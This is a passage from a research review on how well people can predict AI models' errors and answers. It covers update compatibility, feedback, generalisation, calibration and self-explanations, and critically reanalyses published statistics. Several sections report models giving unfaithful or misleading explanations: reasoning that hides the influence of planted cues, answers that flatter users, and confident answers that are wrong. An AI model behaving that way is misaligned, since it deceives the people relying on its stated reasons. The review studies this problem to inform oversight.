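The new version makes half as many errors, but a user who keeps their old habits earns less than half as much. The user loses money on the 10 new errors and gains nothing from the 20 improvements, because they still don't accept the system's answers on those 20 cases. The user benefits from the update only after learning the new boundary. The companion paper's experiments also found that an incompatible update could make the team perform worse even when it made the system more accurate.

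A compatibility of 0.875 is slightly worse than we would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In that case, the new version would be right on about 90% of any group of cases, including the ones the old version got right. The score also doesn't measure how easily users can learn the new errors. If ten errors all involve one obvious type of object, a user might learn to expect them after two or three bad rounds, but ten scattered errors could keep costing the user money indefinitely.

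Bansal and colleagues recommend training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, but they argue that a small loss is often worth accepting for the team's benefit.

### Feedback compared with explanations

In the Marvin game, people learned from seeing the result of each decision. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues compared this kind of feedback with explanations in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018). Their model answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 online workers saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", paired with 100 photographs. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. For the first 50 photographs, the workers with feedback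 learned after each prediction what the model had done. The last 50 were the test, and nobody had feedback on them.

| What people predicted | Best simple rule | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would be right | 58% | 63% | 76% |
| The model's exact answer | 31% | 21% | 51% |

Feedback helped people do much better than they would have by always predicting success or by always giving the model's most common answer to the question.

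Explanations made no significant difference, whether or not people had feedback. The researchers tried bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers (without naming the answers), maps of the words and image regions the model weighted most, and Grad-CAM heatmaps. One likely reason is that many of the model's habits only become visible over several cases. For example, it tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. That is hard to see in a heatmap of one example but easy to notice after a dozen.

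The bars may also have contained too little information. A program trained on the top five confidence figures predicted the model's failures with only 61% accuracy, while one trained on all 1,000 reached 81%. The researchers also tried the task and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

*It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that a researcher specialising in this kind of model predicted its failures with 80% accuracy without any feedback, while another computer vision researcher reached 60%. Two people are too small a sample to show much, but the difference fits the idea that familiarity with a model helps people predict its failures.

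### Generalising from one answer to another

People who use a language model see it answer a few questions and guess how it will do on others, since they can't practise on dozens of examples of every kind. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this process the human generalisation function. It takes a question, the model's answer and a second question, and returns the person's belief that the model will get the second one right.

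To estimate this function, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them a model's answer to another question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about the other, so the researchers focused on pairs where a change was more likely. BERT, a small language model, was trained on the judgements and could predict fairly well whether a belief would change. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

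This kind of inference can make a more capable model less useful than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first soon see that it can only do arithmetic. Users of the second see it solve hard calculus problems, assume it can do all mathematics, and use it for single-variable calculus too. With ten questions of each kind, the first model gets 10 out of 10 right on the questions people give it, and the second gets 20 out of 30. If mistakes cost nothing, the second is still more useful. With Marvin's payoffs, the first earns 40 cents and the second loses 80.

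To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs about each model matched its performance. The score rewards high confidence in the model when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong, and the weight on wrong answers depends on how sure a user must be before using the model. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | User must be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
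|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% level and worst at the 99% level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

The arithmetic and calculus example shows that the problem is possible, but the evidence that GPT-4 had it is thin. At 99%, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people have about questions the model gets wrong, about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The researchers estimated these figures from 500 sampled pairs of questions and give no margins of error, so the one-point gap could easily be noise. People's beliefs were also predicted by BERT, based on a survey about unnamed models. And because the score adjusts for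 how often each model is wrong, it does not measure total harm, and a model that rarely fails can score worse than one that often does.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise badly about what AI can do because they assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its errors were not correlated with how hard people found the problems. But the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder. This effect was about half as strong as when other participants predicted a human's performance. Participants also lost more confidence in the AI when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

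Feedback did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or the AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on this policy and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% gave everything to the AI. Making a system seem human may therefore encourage people to predict it as they would a human. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

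It is less clear that people avoid systems that fail in ways a human wouldn't. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 after five, but hardly depended on whether the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents). The researchers suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn. Participants also predicted whether the tool would succeed on each of the first ten diagrams, but the researchers analysed only the bids, so we don't know which pattern was easier to predict.

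### Teaching people the pattern

If a model's failures have a pattern, one could tell people what it is. An earlier study tried this with GPT-3.5, but people working with the model answered no more questions correctly afterwards. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that correct answers may be the wrong measure, because someone can know that a model will probably fail and still be unable to answer the question alone. They repeated the study but scored people on whether they could tell when to use the model. After reading descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, 18 of 20 participants did better (p = 0.0009).

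The participants were doctoral students and their friends. They saw the same questions both times and there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Teaching also lowered accuracy on some topics. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit.

As models improve, there may be fewer failure patterns to teach users. Stringham and colleagues looked for school mathematics skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%, so a user who had memorised it would still have no warning of the other 89%. The drop partly reflects the cutoff, since a better model will fail a third of the time on fewer skills. But the cutoff also matters in practice, because a warning about a topic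 on which the model is usually right is easy to ignore.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable. But most tests of recent models compare what the models get wrong with what people find hard, rather than asking people to predict failures. This evidence is indirect, but it is relevant if people do rely on human difficulty to guess where a model will fail.

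On several tasks, how hard people find a problem predicts a model's errors better than it did for ChatGPT 3.5 in mathematics. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small models on deliberately confusing computer code. The accuracy of models trained to reason step by step correlated moderately with people's accuracy (0.30 to 0.47), while for other models the correlation was close to zero. In *SciPredict* (2026), models were better at predicting the results of scientific experiments that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own ratings were poor predictors of their accuracy. An expert in the subject may therefore have some idea of when to doubt a model, even without knowing much about the model.

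AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that people would expect them to find easy. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that the leading models of the time solved famous logic puzzles but often failed when the researchers changed the puzzles to make them trivial, apparently because the models had memorised the originals. Someone who had watched a model solve the hard version would reasonably have expected it to solve the easy one. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in spelling puzzles, models missed words that people found easy, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92% of the time.

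With the strongest models, people are also likely to expect failures that don't happen. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. The models' accuracy generally rose with the number of people who had solved a puzzle, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. The researchers looked through these puzzles and found no single reason for its success.

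When a model reasons more, the problems that are hard for it may correspond less closely to those that are hard for people. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs called probes to predict from a model's internal activity, before it answered, whether it would get a mathematics problem right. As they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. On a set of competition problems, the correlation between the probe's predicted difficulty for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The probes also became worse at predicting failures, so part of this drop may be noise in their predictions. The probes still predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did at every level of effort.

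Users can't normally see a model's internal activity, but they can ask how confident it is. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked this of models from six developers. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when other material buried it. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. It rated nearly all its answers above 90%, so its confidence gave users little help in identifying the wrong ones.

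## Language models that explain their answers: what human readers gain

Besides stating its confidence, a language model can explain an answer in words, which researchers call a self-explanation. Users can ask for one about almost anything, and it usually sounds sensible. It improves foresight if reading it helps people predict the model's answer to a different question.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

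A language model writes its output one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far can affect what comes next. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought, the reasoning can influence the answer. Recent reasoning models put this text between tags that separate it from the final answer, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. If the model gives its reasons after the answer, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation, those written reasons cannot have influenced the answer.

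Reasoning written before the answer can still be unfaithful, because a model may lean towards an answer from the start and pick evidence to suit it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. One set of six cues changed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 35% of the time on average. If the note sways the model towards X but its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, a reader will wrongly expect the same answer without the note.

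*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons for doubt. Asking for an explanation can change the answer, and models sometimes invent facts or agree with users to please them. The paper's claim that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer may be too strong. Hase and Potts cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own outputs better than another model could, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

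An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, can still help a reader predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model's output is that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Even if the model retrieved that answer without comparing the two figures, the reader can use the figure for monkeys to predict its answer to "Do monkeys usually live past 40?"

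### What an explanation implies

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced the counterfactual test for explanations in ordinary language. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers, either before or after giving them. Language models then wrote related questions for each explanation, and three people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied to each question. Precision is the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers.

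For example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't often eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations, whether the reasons came before or after the answer. For GPT-4, it was 81% when the reasons came first and 84% when they came after, so writing them first had no clear advantage. On a second task, predicting which of two replies people would prefer, precision was between 85% and 93%, but GPT-4 took the place of the human readers.

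These figures may overstate how useful the explanations are. Only 59% of the related questions had an implied answer, even though the models' questions were meant to have predictable answers. A reader who predicted 80% of those correctly and guessed the rest, getting half right, would be about 68% accurate overall. The study also had no group without explanations. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so a well-informed person might have predicted nearly as well by giving the true answer to every related question.

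The test can at least detect terrible explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

The researchers also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. Among the four explanations of the same answer or question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). They conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict. Noise could partly explain the weak correlation, since each explanation's precision was based on only about six related questions, but a strong link would probably still have shown up.

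In 2025, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions. GPT-4 Turbo explained what it had put in each output, and student annotators checked whether the same points appeared in its output for a related article or patient. In summaries, 81% to 89% of the points reappeared, compared with 51% to 59% in medical suggestions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar gap when GPT-4 Turbo checked its outputs.

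Part of this gap comes from the instructions. The researchers told the models to explain summaries in abstract terms, such as highlighting the main person's key decision. Readers would expect that of almost any summary, so they may learn nothing from an explanation that scores well. Medical advice depends more on details. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be advised to warm up for longer, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, they might be told to stop taking the supplement. The researchers say the explanations helped users predict summaries better, but nobody in the study tried to predict summaries without explanations. The annotators were also checking finished outputs, which is easier than predicting them.

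### Twenty-eight readers predict GPT-4

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* includes the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. They first saw a yes-or-no question, the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4), and a follow-up question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, and briefly wrote how they had decided. In a second phase, they repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer shown.

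Each of the 50 original questions had seven altered versions as follow-ups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 generated three of them. The other four were made with set methods based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation: replacing a key word with a related one, making a word such as "all" weaker or stronger, adding background facts, and changing an assumption to reverse the correct answer. For example, one original question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up with a changed assumption asked about Oscars modified to have the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

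| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption changed | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All", "some" etc. changed | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

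The 2-point gain in accuracy that Hong and Roth report is too small to distinguish from chance, although they conclude that explanations improved people's predictions and call the accuracy gains "measurable". They report no significance test. They say they evaluated 100 questions of each type, which may mean 700 predictions in each phase. The standard error of the difference would then be about 2.6 points, assuming independent answers. But nearly all the percentages in the table fit a total of 350 predictions, or 50 questions with seven follow-ups each. With that number, the standard error would be about 3.7 points, and the gain would amount to seven more correct predictions.

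Comparing the same people's answers to the same questions could make the estimate more precise, but we would need to know how many predictions changed in each direction. With separate groups, it would take about 9,000 independent predictions per group to reliably detect a true gain of 2 points. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit or a small harm. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, practice could also explain part of any real gain.

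Confidence rose much more clearly. On average, people went from roughly "moderately confident" to somewhere between "confident" and "very confident", while still getting more than a third of their predictions wrong. The researchers don't report confidence separately for right and wrong predictions, but the averages show that this confidence extended to the wrong ones. Even if people had rated every correct prediction 5, the maximum, their wrong predictions would have to average 3.3 to produce the overall 4.38. That 3.3 is higher than their average confidence in all predictions before they saw any explanations.

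The type of follow-up question affected people's predictions much more than the explanation did. People found it easiest to predict GPT-4 when the follow-up was close to the original question, and they did worse than chance when an assumption had changed. In the full set of questions, models changed their answer on about 53% of the follow-ups with a changed assumption, so always predicting the same answer, or always predicting a different one, would have been right only about half the time.

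### When the stated reasons carry over

The participants' notes show how they used the explanations. Hong and Roth describe four kinds of case as illustrations but did not count them, so we don't know how common each kind was.

An explanation helped when it gave a criterion that GPT-4 also used to answer the follow-up question. One participant read that American programmes provide free or cheap lunches to eligible students. They could work out from the word "eligible" how the model would answer a question about how many students have a guaranteed lunch.

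In other cases, the explanation only confirmed what people already expected. One participant read in an explanation that the National Zoo in Washington does not currently house harbour seals, and took this as further support for their earlier prediction. Such explanations could make people more confident but no more accurate, since their predictions stay the same.

Explanations were also little help when the follow-up changed a condition they had not addressed. GPT-4's explanation listed several objections to using Oscars as bowling pins: they have a different purpose, they have the wrong shape and weight, and the game would damage them. The modified Oscars have the right shape and weight, but they are still awards. A reader can't tell which objection would decide the new answer. To make that clear, the explanation would have needed a statement such as "any object of the right size and weight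 would work".

Finally, a persuasive detail in an explanation could lead people to abandon a correct prediction. In one explanation, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous when asked a follow-up question, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

### Why the machine judges gained more

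Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, on a much larger set of questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 points and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. These gains are the main support for their claim that explanations consistently help. The human and machine scores are not comparable, however, because the models could decline to make a prediction, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, while people had to make one every time.

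The weaker judge's results on follow-ups written by Llama 3.3 show how much this matters. They compare predictions of GPT-4 with and without its chain-of-thought reasoning.

| Weaker judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it attempted | 55% | 88% |
| Correct, out of those attempted | 84% | 87% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 46% | 76% |

Most of the 30-point gain came from the judge attempting more questions. This has some value, because the judge was usually right on the extra ones. But a fairer comparison would require it to answer every question, as people had to. If it got half of its forced guesses right, its accuracy would rise from 69% to 82%, a gain of about 13 points instead of 30. The same adjustment cuts the stronger judge's gain on these questions from 18 points to about 9. The machines probably benefited more than people, but by a much smaller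 margin than the published figures indicate.

On the questions people had answered, the weaker judge's predictions agreed with theirs 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with explanations. The stronger judge's agreement averaged 57% in both phases. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so neither judge was a good guide to what a particular person would predict.

Researchers have since run larger tests in which machines make the predictions, and the results conflict on which explanations are best. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that reasoning written before the answer helped a machine judge far more than a justification written afterwards. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, explanations written for users helped more than raw reasoning.

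### People reading newer models' reasoning

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it wrote its explanations on request, whereas newer models often produce long reasoning texts by default. Researchers have tested people on these texts too, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of people's predictions with and without them.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could tell which steps in a model's reasoning affected later ones in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on simple arithmetic problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then saw four earlier sentences and picked the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.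 Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, it was the right one only about 40% of the time.

In one example, removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the later sentence, while removing a sentence that restated the facts of the problem did not. The model could do without the restatement because the facts were still in the question, but the filler phrase may have set the order in which it addressed them. People's failure shows that they can't read these texts as a record of what caused what. The test asked only about changes to an intermediate sentence, so it doesn't show that people would mispredict the final answer.

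Two other studies asked people to predict a chatbot's character from its system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it how to behave. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people's predictions correlated with the chatbot's scores on all the traits analysed, but they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. The scores came from activity inside the model, so they may not match what a user would notice in conversation. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people predicted poorly from the prompt and were still inaccurate after a ten-minute conversation. Neither result involved self-explanations, but both suggest that users still have much to learn about how recent chatbots behave.

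*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied whether people could tell when DeepSeek-R1 was wrong. The 125 participants, who had a school background in science and mathematics, each saw eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw the answers either alone or with one kind of explanation.

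| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% | – |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% | 64% |
| Case for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% | 83% |
| Case for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 72% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, and they judged as accurately overall as people who saw the two-sided explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided justifications persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The differences are also close to noise. With about 200 judgements per group,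 the standard error of a difference in accuracy is about 5 points, and the largest improvement was under 7.

The conclusion is more plausible for one-sided justifications, which made people slightly more likely to accept wrong answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

People also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. They may have been right to be suspicious of reasoning they could not follow. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided justifications, even though DeepSeek-R1 had reached the answers and the researchers had a different model, DeepSeek-V3, write the justifications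 afterwards.

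## Language models used in place of human predictors

Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,000 answers from students and still could not tell most explanations apart. Language models make predictions far more cheaply. For *ConSim*, a comparison of ways to extract concepts from text classifiers, Poché and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict 20 outputs in each of 24,560 experimental settings. These nearly half a million predictions cost about $7.

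An experiment like this can show that an explanation contains information that helps some reader predict the model, but not whether people would find and use that information. A language model processes every word of a long explanation, and it may often give the same answers as the model it is predicting because both were trained on similar text. Poché and colleagues call their method an approximation and acknowledge that nobody has proved people would rank the explanations in the same order as a language model does.

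Sun trains a new copy of the network being explained to predict the original's outputs, and uses how much explanations help the copy to estimate how useful they are to people. Sun justifies this with evidence that this measure correlates with people's ratings of usefulness. But such ratings are a poor guide to whether explanations help people predict better, so the correlation is weak support.

### Gain as a share of the room for improvement

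Someone who already predicts a model correctly 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from an explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore divide the simulatability gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, or 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 30%. Zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. The division magnifies noise when accuracy without explanations is already high. At 95%, a one-point error in the measured gain changes the normalised score by 20 points.

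Predictors usually can't score 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Someone who always predicted the most likely answer of Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, would score only 78%.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including the leading models of January 2026. Each question described a case in a few sentences and had two possible answers. Some questions asked whether a patient had heart disease, and others asked whether an employee would soon leave. The follow-up was usually another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two characteristics. Using existing cases avoids the garbled text that automatic edits can produce. Only five of the seven datasets contain real data, although the researchers describe the cases as real. The employee records are synthetic,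 and a program generated the dilemmas about self-driving cars.

Five language models predicted how the tested model would answer each follow-up question, with and without seeing its explanation of its first answer. The table shows the five predictors' average accuracy for some of the tested models.

| Model explained | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
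| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28% |

Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain (the normalised gain). Explanations from the smallest models helped least, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not consistently better. The subject mattered more, with an average normalised gain of 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for the driving dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse (−30%).

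The three weaker predictors also gained more (11 to 12 points) than the two stronger ones (about 5). The difference is smaller as a share of the possible gain, but the weaker predictors still achieved about a third and the stronger ones a little under a quarter. So even if people use explanations much as machines do, their gain would depend on how well they could predict the model unaided.

### How well would "no change" do?

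Without explanations, the predictors too often expected a model to change its answer. When the model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, they made this mistake 12% to 20% of the time. Mayne and colleagues count this drop as a benefit of explanations, but a predictor could avoid the mistake entirely by always predicting the same answer again, without learning anything about the model's reasons.

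If the models kept their answer on 80% of the pairs, always predicting "no change" would score 80%, about what the predictors averaged with explanations. When Qwen3-32B was the predictor, its rate of wrongly predicting a change on the unchanged pairs was 18.4 percentage points lower with explanations. With 80% of pairs unchanged, that drop alone would raise its overall accuracy by 0.8 × 18.4 = 14.7 points. Its accuracy rose by only 11.9 points, so it would have to have become worse at predicting real changes. The same conclusion holds for this predictor if the models kept their answer on more than about 65% of the pairs.

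That would be a serious weakness, since a partner most needs warning when the machine is about to do something different. Hase and Bansal balanced changed and unchanged outputs, but Mayne and colleagues balanced only the correct answers to their questions.

Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study, almost always chose the same option throughout a dataset, so predicting that option every time would have been very accurate. The predictors were right only 69.5% of the time, even with explanations. They saw one answer at a time, so they could not notice this pattern. A person who had worked with the model for an afternoon probably would have noticed it.

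### Explanations borrowed from other models

An explanation might help simply because it discusses the subject sensibly. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation worked better in all five families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, where the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, and smallest for Gemma 3, at 1.7 percentage points.

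In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, while Claude stressed her low salary for someone of her age and education. The follow-up question described a similar woman with a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 answered that she would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's follow-up answer when they had that model's explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

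Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to their own reasoning, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the borrowed explanations were other models' accounts of their own answers. No outside model tried to explain the model in question, or studied a series of its answers first. So the result doesn't support the paper's claim that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs.

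A model could also produce a useful explanation without any insight into how it reached its answer. If GPT-5.2 generally treats short tenure as a warning sign, that view will affect its next answer and will probably also lead it to mention tenure whenever someone asks why an employee might leave. Some of the explanations also came before the answer and could have shaped it directly.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) suggests a better comparison. Its researchers asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They compared these judgements with those of other models, and with those of the same model when it was shown only the prompt and the resulting sentence. Mayne and colleagues could show GPT-5.2 its own answer in a fresh conversation, as if somebody else had written it, and ask for an explanation.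 If that explanation helped predictors just as much, shared opinions would be enough to account for the advantage.

Other evidence on privileged access is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain themselves did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them, even when those other models were more capable. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature than that of other models. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), similarly reports that models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

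The size of the advantage matters more than its cause to someone trying to predict a model, and the advantage is small. Borrowed explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, and the remaining tenth adds roughly half a point to one point of accuracy.

### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the follow-up wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The smallest model had the highest rate, and the leading companies' models had rates of about 6% to 9%. The definition wrongly includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway, and it misses explanations that misled four of the five predictors.

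In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can carry on into a concrete barrier and kill its passengers, two male doctors, a male executive and another man. Or it can swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier, on the grounds that a car should not actively steer into people. When the men and women changed places, both models chose to swerve into the men, though a reader would expect the same choice as before.

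The principle the models gave can't account for both choices. They may have been favouring women, but each model answered each version only once, and four people died whichever option it chose, so a second run might have gone the other way. In a different dilemma with equal deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily". Asking each question twenty times would show whether a model had a steady preference that it left out of its explanation.

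Mayne and colleagues conclude that models give misleading explanations mostly because they have trouble putting into words how they weigh the relevant facts. Hidden bias doesn't seem to be the usual cause. In the questions about income, misleading explanations were more common when the follow-up changed a person's education, but no more common when it changed their race, sex or age. Individual cases can still be worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned over $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education. Its first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both changed at once, we can't tell which one made the difference.

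### Written reasoning and quoted evidence

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which pick out the most influential parts of an input, as LIME does. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or replied "NA" if the passage didn't contain the answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, across 1,204 question pairs.

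For the attributions, a program put the most influential sentence or word from the passage into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
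| Model's reasons after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential text reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

A quoted sentence was much more useful than the smoother version GPT-4o mini wrote from the same evidence, so fluency clearly isn't what helped.

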